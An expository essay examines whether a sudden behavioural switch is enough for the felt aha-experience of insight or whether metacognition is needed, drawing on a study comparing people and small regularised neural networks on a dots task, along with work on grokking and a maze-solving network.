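# Whether a sudden change in behaviour is enough for the felt experience of insight, or whether metacognition is needed

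## What the question asks

In psychology, insight is the sudden discovery of how to solve a problem or do a task better. People who solve a puzzle this way often describe an aha-experience: the answer seems to come all at once, they feel sure it is right, and they feel some pleasure or relief. Psychologists have often treated the abrupt improvement and the feeling as parts of a single event. Very simple computer models of learning give reason to question this, because they can also improve abruptly after a long stretch without progress, and few people would say the models feel anything when they do.

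Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024), in *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, gave 99 people and 99 small artificial neural networks the same task, which contained an unannounced shortcut. About half of each group switched to the shortcut suddenly. In their discussion, they write that present-day machines clearly cannot have aha-moments because machines lack "meta-cognitive awareness", which means conscious awareness of one's own mental state or progress. They also suggest that sudden changes in behaviour, even ones that come out of gradual learning, "could in turn lead to the subjective effects that accompany insights".

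Neither remark is a finding. Löwe and colleagues say in their introduction that their argument is not about subjective experience. Both remarks recur in Löwe's 2024 dissertation, *Insight under the learning lens*, which also leaves consciousness and emotion aside and studies performance. Löwe cites a 2003 paper by Frensch and colleagues and a 2022 paper by Esser, Lustig and Haider for the suggestion that behaviour may lead to feeling.

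The remarks are consistent if a sudden switch in behaviour leads to the feeling only in a learner that already has metacognitive awareness or acquires it because of the switch. They would contradict each other if a switch were enough on its own, because the networks switched and so would have had the feeling, contrary to the remark about machines. A network that switches without having metacognitive awareness or the feeling refutes the claim that a switch guarantees the feeling, but a switch together with metacognitive awareness could still bring it about.

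So the remarks fit together only if something else links behaviour to feeling. In a person, the link could be that she notices she has started to do better and wonders why, or that the improvement contradicts what she expected about how the work was going. Neither can happen in the network. After each trial, the training rule uses the error to adjust the network's connection strengths, but the network computes no estimate of how well it is doing or prediction of when it will improve.

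### Bühler's term and the Gestalt idea

Danek, in *The phenomenology of insight*, traces the term "aha-experience" to the psychologist Karl Bühler. According to Kizilirmak, Galvao Gomes da Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Generation and the subjective feeling of “aha!” are independently related to learning*, Bühler used it to mean the sudden understanding of somebody else's idea or sentence. In this original sense, a person could therefore have an aha-experience without discovering anything or performing differently on a task.

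Bühler's work on the psychology of thought drew on what people said about their thinking afterwards. The encyclopaedia entry *Bühler, Karl* recounts that his Würzburg thesis, published in 1907–1908, started a controversy with Wilhelm Wundt, then the senior figure of experimental psychology, over whether such retrospective introspection was a legitimate method. Studies of the aha-experience still depend on retrospective introspection.

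The Gestalt psychologists, who held that the mind grasps organised wholes before parts, studied insight through behaviour. Wolfgang Köhler, one of the school's founders, worked with chimpanzees on Tenerife between 1913 and 1917. Löwe retells one case, in which a banana hung too high for the chimpanzee Sultan to reach. Sultan gave up jumping for it, paced about, stopped in front of a box, tipped it towards the banana, climbed on and jumped. Köhler counted a solution as insightful only if it took account of the structure of the whole situation, and he could judge this only from the animal's behaviour.

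Gestalt psychologists explained insight as restructuring, a change in how a person mentally represents a problem or task. Their model was the ambiguous figure, in which the viewer suddenly sees something else although the lines on the page stay the same. On this view, the aha in problem solving is the felt sign of such a reorganisation, as the review *Gestalt’s Perspective on Insight, a Recap Based on Recent Behavioral and Neuroscientific* (2023) explains. Later psychologists turned the idea into a theory of why people get stuck. As Friedlander and Fine (2018) summarise it in *The Penny Drops*, prior knowledge leads the solver to impose a constraint that the problem does not contain, and the solution follows quickly once that constraint is removed. The standard illustration is the nine-dot puzzle, in which the solver must draw four connected straight lines through a three-by-three grid of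 dots. Most people assume without noticing that the lines must stay inside the square.

### Four things called insight

Research on insight began partly from reports and partly from behaviour, and the word "insight" now covers both and more. Zander, Öllinger and Volz (2016), in *Intuition and Insight*, found that researchers disagree on whether any conditions are necessary or sufficient for an insight to have occurred. Kizilirmak and colleagues list definitions that would classify the same solver differently. Some researchers count any solution to a puzzle that calls for a creative association, while others count a solution only if the solver reports an aha. Others accept a sudden shift from incomprehension to understanding, even if the experimenter supplies the answer, and some require restructuring. Friedlander and Fine note that much of the older work was circular, because it defined insight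 problems as those that need insight and then inferred insight from their solution. Yet people can solve the same puzzle either step by step or in a flash.

An everyday example helps distinguish the meanings. A commuter has driven to her office by the main road every day for a year, although a lane behind the station would save her ten minutes. One Tuesday she takes the lane, and she does so every working day afterwards.

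Her change of route is a **behavioural switch**, an abrupt change in how a learner performs a task, visible in accuracy or, as here, in time. Switches that are sudden, come after a variable delay and occur in only some learners are called insight-like behaviour, whether or not the learner experiences anything. A traffic camera could establish that she switched. She could also switch without noticing. Suppose that every hold-up on the main road slightly weakened her habit of taking it, until one morning she took the lane instead while listening to the radio. If a colleague asked her that week how she drives to work, she would still describe the main road.

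**Restructuring** can happen without changing how she drives. She has always pictured the railway as a wall between her home and the office. A weekend walk under the station bridge joins the two sides in her mental map, but on Monday she drives the old way out of habit. She may never put the change into words or feel anything about it. It might show only if somebody asked her to point towards the office from the far side of the tracks.

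Another change is **newly reportable knowledge**. A learner can report explicit knowledge and knows she has it, whereas implicit knowledge shapes her behaviour even though she cannot report it or is not confident she has it. Suppose a colleague tells the commuter that the lane is quicker. She believes this and can report it, but keeps to the main road because she likes the view. Her map gains a fact but is otherwise unchanged. Experiments on intuition show the opposite case, in which behaviour reflects knowledge that people cannot report. Zander and colleagues describe a task in which people can correctly judge whether three words share a hidden associate even when they cannot name it.

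The last term is the **aha-experience** itself, which researchers have not agreed how to define. According to the study *It's a kind of magic*, the common core is that a solution suddenly comes to mind. Half asleep, the commuter might feel sure that she has found a better route to work, then wake to find that there is nothing to remember. There is better evidence for a less extreme case, in which the solution is wrong. She suddenly thinks that the alley by the bakery must lead to the office, and the next morning she drives into a dead end. In the study *What about False Insights*, people reported aha-experiences with wrong solutions, though weaker ones than with right solutions. The finding shows that the feeling can occur when the solution is wrong. But someone with a wrong solution still holds a new belief, so it leaves open whether the feeling can occur with no change of thought at all.

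People can also have the feeling without discovering the answer themselves, as when a passenger points out the lane and the commuter says "of course". Kizilirmak and colleagues allowed for this in an experiment where 20 young adults tried to recognise objects in photographs reduced to pure black and white. Those who failed then saw the original photograph. After every picture, solved or not, participants said whether they had had an aha. Finding the answer oneself and having an aha were each independently associated with better memory a week later.

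### Metacognition and consciousness

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own mental processes. Schwartz and Cleary (2025), in *Tulving’s (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited*, separate object-level processes, such as remembering or attending, from meta-level processes, through which a person reflects on them. Their clearest example is having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The person cannot recall the word because they cannot access its stored form, but the feeling that they are about to recall it can have other sources, such as the familiarity of the question or related facts they did recall.

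Schwartz and Cleary are arguing against the assumption that mental processes, behaviour and experience go closely together, which the memory researcher Endel Tulving named the Doctrine of Concordance. They accept that the three often do, but claim that one process may produce the behaviour and a different process the experience. They count aha-experiences among the areas where research has gained from taking this possibility seriously. In the commuter's case, whatever led her to take the lane may have little to do with whatever makes her feel that she has discovered something.

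If the aha-experience requires metacognition, how much it demands of the commuter depends on what counts as metacognition. The least demanding kind is a metacognitive monitor, which is any process, conscious or not, that represents or predicts the system's own performance. The commuter's brain may keep a running estimate of how long the drive takes and register that today's was short, without her noticing. A navigation device that tracks the errors in its own predicted arrival times also has a monitor in this sense.

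A metacognitive feeling is a feeling about one's own mental processes, such as confidence in an answer or a sense of getting close to one. The commuter can feel sure about the lane without thinking about herself. A reflective judgement is a thought about oneself, such as "I was stuck in a habit and I have found a better way". It requires some concept of oneself as someone who thinks and learns, which a small child or a chimpanzee may lack. The awareness that Löwe and colleagues say machines lack is conscious, so an unconscious monitor would not provide it. Their phrase could cover either a bare feeling of confidence or a full judgement about oneself.

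If machines have no consciousness of any kind, that alone explains why they lack aha-moments, just as it explains why they feel no pain, and metacognition is not part of the explanation. We can learn something about insight from their remark only if the networks lack metacognition in particular.

The philosopher Ned Block distinguished two kinds of consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, and access-conscious if it is available for report, reasoning and the control of action. The commuter's knowledge of the lane is access-conscious when she can tell a passenger about it and plan her morning around it. If there was also something it was like for her when the lane struck her as the answer, that experience was phenomenally conscious. Philosophers dispute whether either kind can occur without the other.

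The aha-experience, in the ordinary sense, is phenomenal, meaning that it feels like something to have it. Experimenters learn of it through reports, but a report directly shows only that some state was available for reporting. Experimenters must infer that the state also felt like something. This inference is safe for healthy adults but much less safe for a machine that produces text.

### What "sufficient" and "requires" can mean

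The claim that a behavioural switch is sufficient for the aha-experience may mean that the switch causes the experience. The commuter finds herself on the lane, arrives early, and this sets off the aha. A cause can depend on background conditions, as a match needs oxygen to light, and here those conditions may well include a monitor or an ability to reflect. The causal reading fits the suggestion by Löwe and colleagues that behavioural change could "lead to" the subjective effects. To test it, an experimenter would have to produce the switch without relying on the learner's understanding, for instance by making the better response physically easier, and then see whether aha reports become more frequent than in learners whose behaviour has not changed. The experimenter would also need to check the timing, because the switch could not be the cause if the feeling reliably came first.

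Someone might instead mean that the switch is all there is to the feeling, just as crossing the line first is all there is to winning a race. This is constitutive sufficiency. If it is true, the commuter who switched while listening to the radio had an aha-moment, whatever she says. One well-established case of a switch without the feeling would refute it. A correlation couldn't establish it, however close, because a cause and its effect can be just as closely correlated. It would need support from a theory of what consciousness is. Löwe and colleagues implicitly reject it when they deny that networks which switch have aha-moments.

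The weakest reading treats the switch as good evidence of the feeling. How good depends on a ratio, which Bayes' rule makes explicit:

P(F | S) / P(not F | S) = [P(F) / P(not F)] × [P(S | F) / P(S | not F)]

The odds that a learner had the feeling, given that she switched, equal the odds before anyone looked at her behaviour, multiplied by how many times more probable a switch is with the feeling than without it. Researchers can estimate that multiplier in people by comparing behaviour with reports. The network study is relevant to the probability of a switch without the feeling, because it describes a way to get a sudden switch in a system that the study's researchers assume feels nothing. If human brains learn by a similar route, switches without the feeling may be more common than psychologists supposed. A multiplier measured in people does not apply to machines, because the starting odds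 are different and whatever links feeling to behaviour in people may be absent.

"Requires" is ambiguous in the same way. If the aha-experience causally requires metacognition, disrupting a solver's monitoring should prevent the feeling even when their behaviour still changes suddenly. An experimenter could test this by giving solvers a distracting second task, or false information about how close they are to the answer, and checking whether aha reports drop or change while performance stays the same.

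If the requirement is constitutive, metacognition is part of what an aha is. The certainty people describe makes this plausible, since being sure of an answer is a feeling about one's own thinking. A solver who felt surprise and pleasure but no certainty would then not be having an aha. The relevant evidence is which features always appear in people's reports of ahas. If solvers still reported ahas without feeling certain, certainty at least would not be essential.

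On an evidential reading, the claim is that a learner without metacognition probably has no aha-experiences. Löwe and colleagues reason this way about machines. Supporting the claim would require learners whose feeling of insight and metacognition can be assessed separately. These are hard to find outside the human species, because animals such as Köhler's chimpanzee Sultan cannot report on either.

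Any of these requirements may hold for one kind of metacognition but not another. For example, the commuter's aha might causally require an unconscious estimate of her journey time but no judgement about herself. The switch would then be enough to trigger the feeling in her, because she has a monitor that makes this estimate, but not in a learner without one.

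## How gradual learning produces a sudden switch

The networks that Löwe and colleagues trained have no component for detecting a better strategy, and their learning rule and learning rate stay the same from the first trial to the last. Yet about half of them kept using a poor strategy for some time after a better one became available, then switched abruptly. The delay and the abrupt switch result from a multiplication inside the network, combined with a small penalty that keeps one of the multiplied numbers near zero.

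### The dots task and its hidden rule

On each trial, a participant saw a cloud of 200 moving dots for two seconds and pressed one of two keys. The dots were all orange or all purple. Some of them drifted together in one of four diagonal directions while the rest moved in random other directions. The correct key was X for movement towards the upper left or lower right, and M for movement along the other diagonal. Nobody told participants which features of the cloud mattered, so they had to work out the rule from the happy or sad face that followed each response.

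Difficulty depended on the share of dots that moved together, which ranged from 45% on the easiest trials to 5% on the hardest. Before colour became useful, participants answered correctly on 91% of the easiest trials but only about 60% of the hardest, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The experiment ran in blocks of 100 trials. In the first four blocks, colour varied at random. From the fifth block on, orange always went with X and purple with M, but the experimenters did not announce the change. The motion rule still worked, so participants could keep using it. But colour was always easy to see, so participants who used it could answer almost every trial correctly, however noisy the motion. They had 400 trials to discover this before the experimenters told them about the colour rule and ran a final block.

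Accuracy on the hardest trials shows which participants have found the colour shortcut. It had stayed level while motion was the only guide, so a later jump must come from using colour rather than from seeing the motion better.

Löwe and colleagues ran two further experiments to check whether the feedback, or the frustration of near-impossible trials, pushed people into looking for something else. In the first, with 61 participants, the hardest clouds had no coherent motion at all and the main task gave no feedback on individual trials. Löwe's dissertation reports that about a fifth of these participants switched suddenly, well below the share in the main experiment. In the second, 29 participants did not see the two hardest levels until the sixth block. By the end they answered 89% of the hardest trials correctly, the same as a group that had faced such trials from the first block. Feedback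 may therefore make switches more common, but people can switch without it and without a long run of hard trials.

The main results come from 99 people. The experimenters excluded another 96 who had not reached 85% accuracy on the three easier levels by the end of the fourth block. The finding that half of participants switched therefore applies to people who had already mastered the motion rule, although earlier studies without such a cut-off found similar switches.

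### Measuring suddenness

A network cannot fill in a questionnaire, so Löwe and colleagues needed a test of suddenness that used performance alone. They fitted an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to each learner's accuracy on the hardest trials over time:

y = (y_max − y_min) / (1 + e^(−m(t − t_s))) + y_min

Here y_min is the learner's accuracy before colour became useful, and y_max is the level the curve rises to. The curve is steepest at t_s, which is treated as the moment of the switch, and m sets how sharply it bends. The slope at t_s is m(y_max − y_min)/4. If a learner climbs from 60% to 90% with m = 2, accuracy rises by 15 percentage points per unit of time at the switch. With m = 0.4, it rises by 3 points per unit of time.

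Accuracy also varies by chance, so some curves will look steep even when no sudden switch has occurred. To measure how steep such curves can get, the researchers gave 20 other people the same task but left colour random throughout, so there was no rule to discover. A participant in the main experiment counted as a sudden switcher only if their slope, after a correction for how well the curve fitted, was steeper than the steepest in this control group. The researchers applied the same test to the networks, using 99 control networks.

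The test has two weaknesses. The slope mixes the speed of a change with its size, so a person with a small, instant improvement may fail while someone with a large improvement at a moderate pace passes. The bar may also be a little higher for networks than for people, because the steepest of 99 controls will tend to be steeper than the steepest of 20. Neither weakness seems likely to overturn the main result. Reaction times, which were not used in the classification, also fell at the switch, from 972 to 819 milliseconds on average. Of the 49 people the test picked out, 39 said afterwards that they had used colour.

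| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden switchers | 49 of 99 | 46 of 99 |
| Average delay after colour became useful | 130 trials | 175 trials |
| Standard deviation of the delay | 95 trials | 105 trials |
| Accuracy on the hardest trials just before the switch | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on the hardest trials just after the switch | 83% | 86% |

Both groups met all three conditions for insight-like behaviour. In people, the change often took a few trials, or 15 to 30 seconds. The delays in both groups were statistically compatible with a switch that could come at any time. However, each group had fewer than 50 switchers, so the test could easily have missed a moderate departure from that pattern.

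The researchers built in some of the resemblance. They paired each network with one person and tuned its motion input so that the two made errors at similar rates before colour became useful. They also chose the learning rate to match people's average speed. They did not tune each network to switch when its paired person did, and networks that switched were no more likely than chance to be paired with people who switched. The model reproduces the pattern across a group but cannot predict which people will find the rule.

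### Two inputs, two weights and two gates

The network is small and receives one number for motion and one for colour. The sign of each number corresponds to one of the two keys. When colour is informative, its input is about +0.22 if one key is correct and about −0.22 if the other is. The motion input works the same way but is weaker on harder trials.

The network multiplies each input by a weight and by a gate. It then adds the two results and a little random noise, η, and chooses a key by the sign of the total:

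output = g_m w_m x_m + g_c w_c x_c + η

The letters g, w and x stand for gate, weight and input, with m for motion and c for colour. All four gates and weights start at 0.01 and change with learning. After every trial, training adjusts them to reduce a quantity called the loss:

L = ½(output − y)² + λ(|g_m| + |g_c|)

The first part measures how far the output was from the correct answer, y, which is +1 or −1. The second part is a penalty on the absolute size of the gates, a form of regularisation called an L1 penalty. Its strength, λ, was 0.07. Löwe and colleagues compare the penalty to a limit on how many things a person takes into account when deciding.

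Training uses gradient descent, which moves each number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If e is the remaining error, y − output, the steps for colour are:

Δw_c = α x_c g_c e + ξ_w

Δg_c = α x_c w_c e − α λ sign(g_c) + ξ_g

The steps for motion have the same form. The learning rate α was 0.6 throughout. Each ξ is a new random number, with a standard deviation of 0.05, that represents noise in learning.

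The error changes the weight in proportion to the gate, and the gate in proportion to the weight, so when either is close to zero, the error barely changes the other. The penalty acts only on the gate, and it pulls the gate towards zero with the same force however small the gate is.

While colour is random, the colour input agrees with the correct answer on only half the trials, so its effects on the gate cancel out over time, and the penalty drives the colour gate to almost zero. The colour weight then stops learning from errors, because its step is multiplied by the value of the gate. The weight still drifts, because it receives noise and no penalty pulls it back.

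### When the colour gate opens

Now colour becomes predictive. Take a network whose colour gate is just above zero. Leaving noise aside, the gate grows only if colour input times colour weight times remaining error exceeds the penalty:

x_c w_c e > λ

Löwe and colleagues found that, at the start of the colour phase, the colour weight had an average size of 1.2 in networks that would later switch and 0.4 in those that would not. Suppose the input is 0.22 and the remaining error is 0.5. For the larger weight, the product is 0.22 × 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.132. This is more than the penalty of 0.07, so the gate opens by 0.6 × (0.132 − 0.07), or about 0.037, on that trial. For the smaller weight, the product is only 0.044, so the penalty pushes the gate shut again. With this input and error, the gate opens only if the weight is above about 0.64.

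Once the colour gate starts to open, learning accelerates. One such trial adds about 0.0007 to the weight when the gate is at 0.01, but 0.013, twenty times as much, when it is at 0.2. The larger weight makes the gate open faster, which in turn makes the weight grow faster. Growth slows only when colour has brought the output close to the right answer, leaving little error to drive it. The remaining error is then also too small to keep the motion gate open against its penalty. Among the networks that switched, the average colour gate rose from about zero to 0.7 by the end of the colour phase, while the average motion gate fell from 0.5 to 0.2.

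Having to choose between two keys makes the change sharper. On a trial where motion gives no information, accuracy depends on how large the colour signal is compared with the output noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.05. With a weight of 1.2 again and a gate of 0.01, the signal is under 0.003 and the network answers about 52% of such trials correctly, too close to chance to distinguish from guessing in a few dozen trials. With a gate of 0.2, the average at the moment of the switch, it answers about 85% correctly, so accuracy has risen most of the way while the gate still has much further to rise.

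The size of the error matters as well as the weight. On an easy trial, motion may already bring the output near the right answer, leaving an error of only 0.2. Even a weight of 1.2 then gives a product of 0.053, too small to open the gate. This may explain a result that surprised Löwe and colleagues. Before colour became useful, the networks that later switched were slightly worse at the hardest trials than the others (58% correct against 64%). Their larger errors would have left more for colour to correct. In people, the two groups did not differ reliably beforehand.

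### Silent knowledge and the need for noise

Löwe and colleagues use the term "silent knowledge" for the information stored in the colour weight while its gate is closed. At the start of the colour phase, future switchers and non-switchers differed only in their weights. Their colour gates were equally near zero, so no test of the networks' choices could have distinguished the two groups by their use of colour.

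What the weights contain at that point can hardly be called knowledge, because colour had been random until then and there had been nothing to learn about it. A weight of 1.2 came from accumulated noise and could as easily have drifted to −1.2. The gate would then open in the negative direction, and the product of the two would be the same. The weight therefore carries no information about which colour goes with which key, or whether colour will matter at all, but it does help the network learn about colour faster if colour turns out to be useful.

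Information about the rule does build up a little later, while the network's choices barely show it. In the first five trials after colour became predictive, the learning signal at the colour gate was already about five times as large in future switchers as in the others (0.05 against 0.01). The average switch in behaviour came some 170 trials later.

To test whether the weights cause the switch, the researchers trained a new set of 99 networks. Just as colour became predictive, they set every network's motion and colour weights to the average sizes found in the earlier switchers and left the gates unchanged. The share of networks that switched rose from 46.5% to 70.7%. A large colour weight therefore makes a switch more likely, but nearly three in ten networks still did not switch. In those networks, the errors and noise on later trials must have prevented it.

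Noise gives some networks a large colour weight. When the researchers removed the noise from the learning steps, no network switched, because every colour weight stayed too small to push the gate open against the penalty. As they added noise, the share of networks that switched rose to 100%. Adding noise to only the colour weight and gate was enough to produce switches, but adding it to only the motion weight and gate was not. Noise in the weights also had a larger effect than the same amount in the gates, presumably because the penalty keeps removing what noise adds to a gate.

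A rough calculation shows that random drift can move the weights far enough. The networks went through 800 trials before colour became useful. Over that many trials, random steps of 0.05 with nothing to oppose them would typically move a weight about 0.05 × √800 ≈ 1.4 from its starting point, which is the right order of magnitude. The networks had 400 more practice trials than the people, which gave their weights longer to drift.

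This account depends on how far a weight has drifted in either direction. Löwe and colleagues added up the noise each network had received, found no difference between switchers and non-switchers, and concluded that momentary fluctuations matter most. But they compared averages, in which positive and negative drift cancel out. The figures in Löwe's dissertation fit this account. At the start of the colour phase, the accumulated noise in the colour weight averaged close to zero in both groups, but its standard deviation was 0.8 among switchers and 0.5 among non-switchers.

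The noise experiment also limits what the match between 49 people and 46 networks can tell us. Depending on the noise level, anywhere from none to all of the networks switched, so the model did not predict that half would. The published article also does not explain why the share of switchers reached 100% at a noise level of about 0.05 in this experiment, when fewer than half switched at 0.05 in the main run.

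### Changing the penalty

A stronger L1 penalty made switches rarer and later, because a larger λ means the gate opens only with a larger weight or a larger error. The researchers set λ to 0.07 arbitrarily, so here too the close match with people depends on a choice they made.

They also tried another kind of penalty. An L2 penalty grows with the square of a gate's size, and its pull on a gate is therefore proportional to that size. For a gate of 0.01 and the same λ, the pull is 0.0007 instead of 0.07. A colour weight of 0.4, which could not open the gate in the example above, now does so easily. Small gates meet almost no resistance, and one would expect nearly every network to find the rule early. The supplementary results in Löwe's dissertation bear this out, and they include networks with no penalty at all:

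| Penalty on the gates | Switched, simple network | Average delay, simple network | Switched, network with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 46 of 99 | 175 trials | 18 of 99 |
| L2 | 96% | 100 trials | 51 of 99 |
| None | 99% | 70 trials | 78 of 99 |

Almost all the simple networks with an L2 penalty still switched abruptly, and most did so early. Those with no penalty learned to use colour more gradually. Both kinds did better at the task than the L1 networks, which missed a useful rule half the time. If something like an L1 penalty operates in people, it must have some benefit that this task does not reveal. Löwe and colleagues suggest it might help in more complicated settings, where a learner has to keep several tasks or features separate.

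The last column comes from larger networks, with 48 units in a layer between input and output, which the researchers built to check that the result was not a quirk of the tiny model. Sudden switches appeared here too, but the results weaken the claim that only an L1 penalty produces human-like behaviour. With an L2 penalty, 51 of 99 networks switched, almost exactly the human figure, whereas 18 did with an L1 penalty. The L1 networks had a wider spread of delays, but at this size an L1 penalty is not needed to produce a sudden switch in only some networks.

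### Plateaus in linear networks

Multiplication can produce a long delay followed by rapid improvement, even without a penalty term. Löwe and colleagues cite 2014 work by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli on deep linear networks, in which signals pass through several layers of weights that only multiply and add. During gradient descent, the error in these networks can plateau for a long time and then fall quickly.

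The simplest case has two numbers, a and b, whose product u should reach 1. Each changes in proportion to the size of the other. If they start equal, u grows at a rate of 2u(1 − u). If both start at 0.01, as in the dots network, u starts at 0.0001 and grows at a rate of about 0.0002. By the time u reaches 0.5, it is growing at a rate of 0.5, 2,500 times faster. The learning rule stays the same throughout, but growth is slow for most of the time because both numbers are still small.

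Löwe and colleagues note in the journal version of their study, but not in the March 2024 preprint, that the gated network is equivalent to a two-layer linear network. Its rapid rise is therefore related to this plateau effect, but the plateau alone does not explain why only some learners switch. Without a penalty or noise, any network that starts slightly above zero will eventually leave the plateau, and networks with identical starting points will leave after the same delay. The L1 penalty adds a barrier that a network may never cross, and the noise determines which networks cross it and when.

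### Grokking

A better-known example of delayed improvement is grokking. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) recounts that Power and colleagues first described it in small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The networks were learning modular arithmetic, which wraps round like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 gives 2 on a twelve-hour dial. They soon answered nearly every training problem correctly but did no better than chance on problems they had not seen. After they had trained for many times longer, their accuracy on the unseen problems rose to almost 100%.

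The networks had first memorised their examples and only later came to use a general rule. This is puzzling because a network that makes no mistakes on its training problems seems to have nothing left to correct. Most current explanations rely on weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. In *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025), Musat argues that once the training error reaches zero, gradient descent in effect searches among the error-free solutions for the one with the smallest weights. Musat proves this for the limiting case in which the learning rate and the weight decay both approach zero.

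Khanh, Hoa and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, use the same idea to explain how long the wait lasts. The norm of a network is a measure of the overall size of its weights. Memorising needs a large norm, because the network has to store many separate answers, while the general rule needs a smaller one. Weight decay shrinks the norm by a roughly constant fraction per step, and the rule takes over when the norm has fallen far enough. Up to a constant factor, the delay is

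(1/γ) × log(squared norm when memorising / squared norm after grokking)

where γ is the rate of shrinkage per step. If γ is 0.001 and the logarithm is about 2, the wait is on the order of 2,000 steps. Because of the logarithm, a much larger gap between the two solutions lengthens the wait only modestly. In their experiments the ratio of squared norms ran from 7.5 to 28.5, a nearly fourfold range that should stretch the delay by about two thirds.

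Their 293 training runs fit the law well, with the delay shrinking in proportion as they raised the weight decay or the learning rate. In a different task where the norm grew instead of shrinking, all 15 runs generalised without any delay, as the theory requires. The proof is less secure than the fit because it assumes that the network behaves almost linearly around the memorised solution. This formally requires layers far wider than 2,000 units, and theirs had 128. Khanh and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that the measured norms closely followed an exponential curve.

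Researchers still disagree about what happens just before the improvement. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), a companion to the delay-law paper, argues that the immediate signal is a change in the network's internal representation, whose activity becomes concentrated in fewer dimensions. Its evidence is 30 control runs with equal norms. It also describes Kumar and colleagues' proposal that the network barely changes its internal features at first and later starts to learn new ones. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* reviews other work that emphasises the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes. In one such study, Lee and colleagues made grokking more than fifty times faster by amplifying the slowly varying part of the learning signal.

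Grokking resembles the switch in the dots task, but regularisation has opposite effects in the two. More weight decay makes grokking happen sooner by pushing the network towards the better solution, whereas a larger penalty delays the switch in the dots network by holding the better solution back. In grokking, the arithmetic rule is present from the start and the network has to replace a memorised solution that fails on new problems, while the colour rule in the dots task is introduced partway through and competes with a motion rule that still works. A sudden improvement after a delay is therefore weak evidence about what happened inside the learner, even when we know that the learner was a neural network trained by gradual steps.

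### A maze network's "Eureka" phenomenon

Medeiros (2026), in *TACIT*, reports another kind of jump. TACIT is a network that turns a picture of a maze into a picture of the same maze with the correct path marked in red. It changes the image in small steps from time 0, the unsolved maze, to time 1, the solution. Medeiros followed 20 mazes through 50 steps each and measured how much of the correct path had appeared. This was zero up to time 0.68, about 25% at 0.70 and almost 100% at 0.72, with every part of the path appearing at once. Medeiros calls this the "Eureka phenomenon", compares it directly to human insight, and likens the period before any of the path appears to the incubation of an idea.

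This jump happens while a fully trained network produces one answer, not during learning. TACIT improved steadily during training, and Medeiros notes that its learning curve lacks the dramatic break sometimes seen in grokking. The jump also came at exactly the same time in all 20 mazes, so it had neither the variable delay nor the selectivity of insight-like behaviour.

The way Medeiros measured progress may have created the jump. The network learned from images that blend evenly from the unsolved maze to the solved one, so a pixel on the path should fade steadily from white through pink to red. If a pixel counts as part of the path only when it is red enough, every path pixel will pass the test at about the same moment, in every maze. Two of Medeiros's observations support this explanation. Faint pink often appears along the whole path before time 0.3, when the measured share is still zero,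 and the route from problem to solution is so nearly straight that five large steps work almost as well as a hundred small ones. The jump also takes up 2% of the process, which is exactly one step out of 50, the shortest change the measurement could have detected.

This objection applies less to the dots network. Its accuracy exaggerates the speed of the change, as the example with the two gate sizes showed, but its gates and weights also change at an accelerating rate.

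### What the network explains and what it leaves out

In the dots network, ordinary error correction, with noise and a penalty on the gates, is enough for a switch that is sudden, delayed and selective. Abrupt improvement is therefore not good evidence that insight depends on a special process separate from ordinary learning, as psychologists have often inferred. Earlier computer models of insight used extra mechanisms to get a similar result. One by Collins and Koechlin keeps several strategies in reserve and moves between them as the task requires. Another, by Hélie and Sun, has separate modules for explicit and implicit knowledge, and an insight occurs when an internal measure of confidence crosses a threshold. A third, by Dubey and colleagues, relies on metacognitive monitoring. Löwe and colleagues reproduced the behaviour without any of these mechanisms, and their networks did not have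 to start failing before they changed strategy.

The result does not rule out such machinery in people, because two systems can behave alike for different reasons. The researchers describe their model as conceptual rather than a realistic picture of the brain. Evidence that human brains use anything like the model's penalty is so far indirect. Löwe and colleagues report that in a follow-up study of daytime naps, how steeply the brain's electrical activity fell off at higher frequencies during sleep predicted who would discover the hidden rule. Other researchers have linked this steepness to regularisation, but only indirectly.

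It is unclear whether the network restructures anything. Löwe and colleagues describe it at one point as free of complex mechanisms such as restructuring, and at another as a demonstration that fast restructuring can occur in a simple system. Both descriptions can be defended. The network moves from relying on motion to relying on colour, which changes how it represents the task. But it had an input for colour from the beginning and only had to strengthen it, whereas someone stuck on the nine-dot puzzle has to think of a kind of line they had not considered.

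The task also leaves out the search that comes before many insights. Someone working on a puzzle knows it has a solution they have not found, whereas participants in the dots experiment had a method that worked and no reason to suspect a better one. Participants who are not looking for a solution would not necessarily feel stuck, although the researchers treat the delay before the switch as the counterpart of being stuck because the learner does not yet see the solution.

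The researchers do not address the experience of insight, and nothing in the model could represent it. The network stores no record of past errors, so it cannot compare its performance before and after the switch.

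## Whether a behavioural switch shows that the learner has noticed anything

Unlike the networks, the people who did the dots task could say what they had noticed. After the eighth block, before revealing the colour rule, Löwe and colleagues asked them whether they had noticed a rule, how long it had taken them, and whether they had paid attention to colour when choosing. The answers show how well a sudden switch predicts a report, which matters because researchers studying a network or an animal have only its behaviour to go on.

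### Switches and reports in the dots task

Of the 99 participants, 49 switched suddenly, 57 said they had used colour, and 39 did both. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Said they had used colour | Did not say so | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden switch | 39 | 10 | 49 |
| No sudden switch | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Total | 57 | 42 | 99 |

Löwe and colleagues note that 80% of the sudden switchers reported using colour, and conclude that their behavioural measure is a valid indicator of sudden insight. But 58% of all participants reported using colour, so a participant picked at random would probably have done so too. Bayes' rule can separate this base rate from the evidence a switch adds, using reported colour use in place of the feeling. Before considering behaviour, the odds of a report are 57 to 42, or about 1.4. Sudden switches occurred in 68% of those who reported using colour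 and in 24% of the others, so a switch multiplies the odds by 2.9, to 3.9. A switch is therefore useful but modest evidence of a report, raising its probability from 58% to 80%. The lack of a switch is weaker evidence against a report, since 18 of the 50 people without one still said they had used colour.

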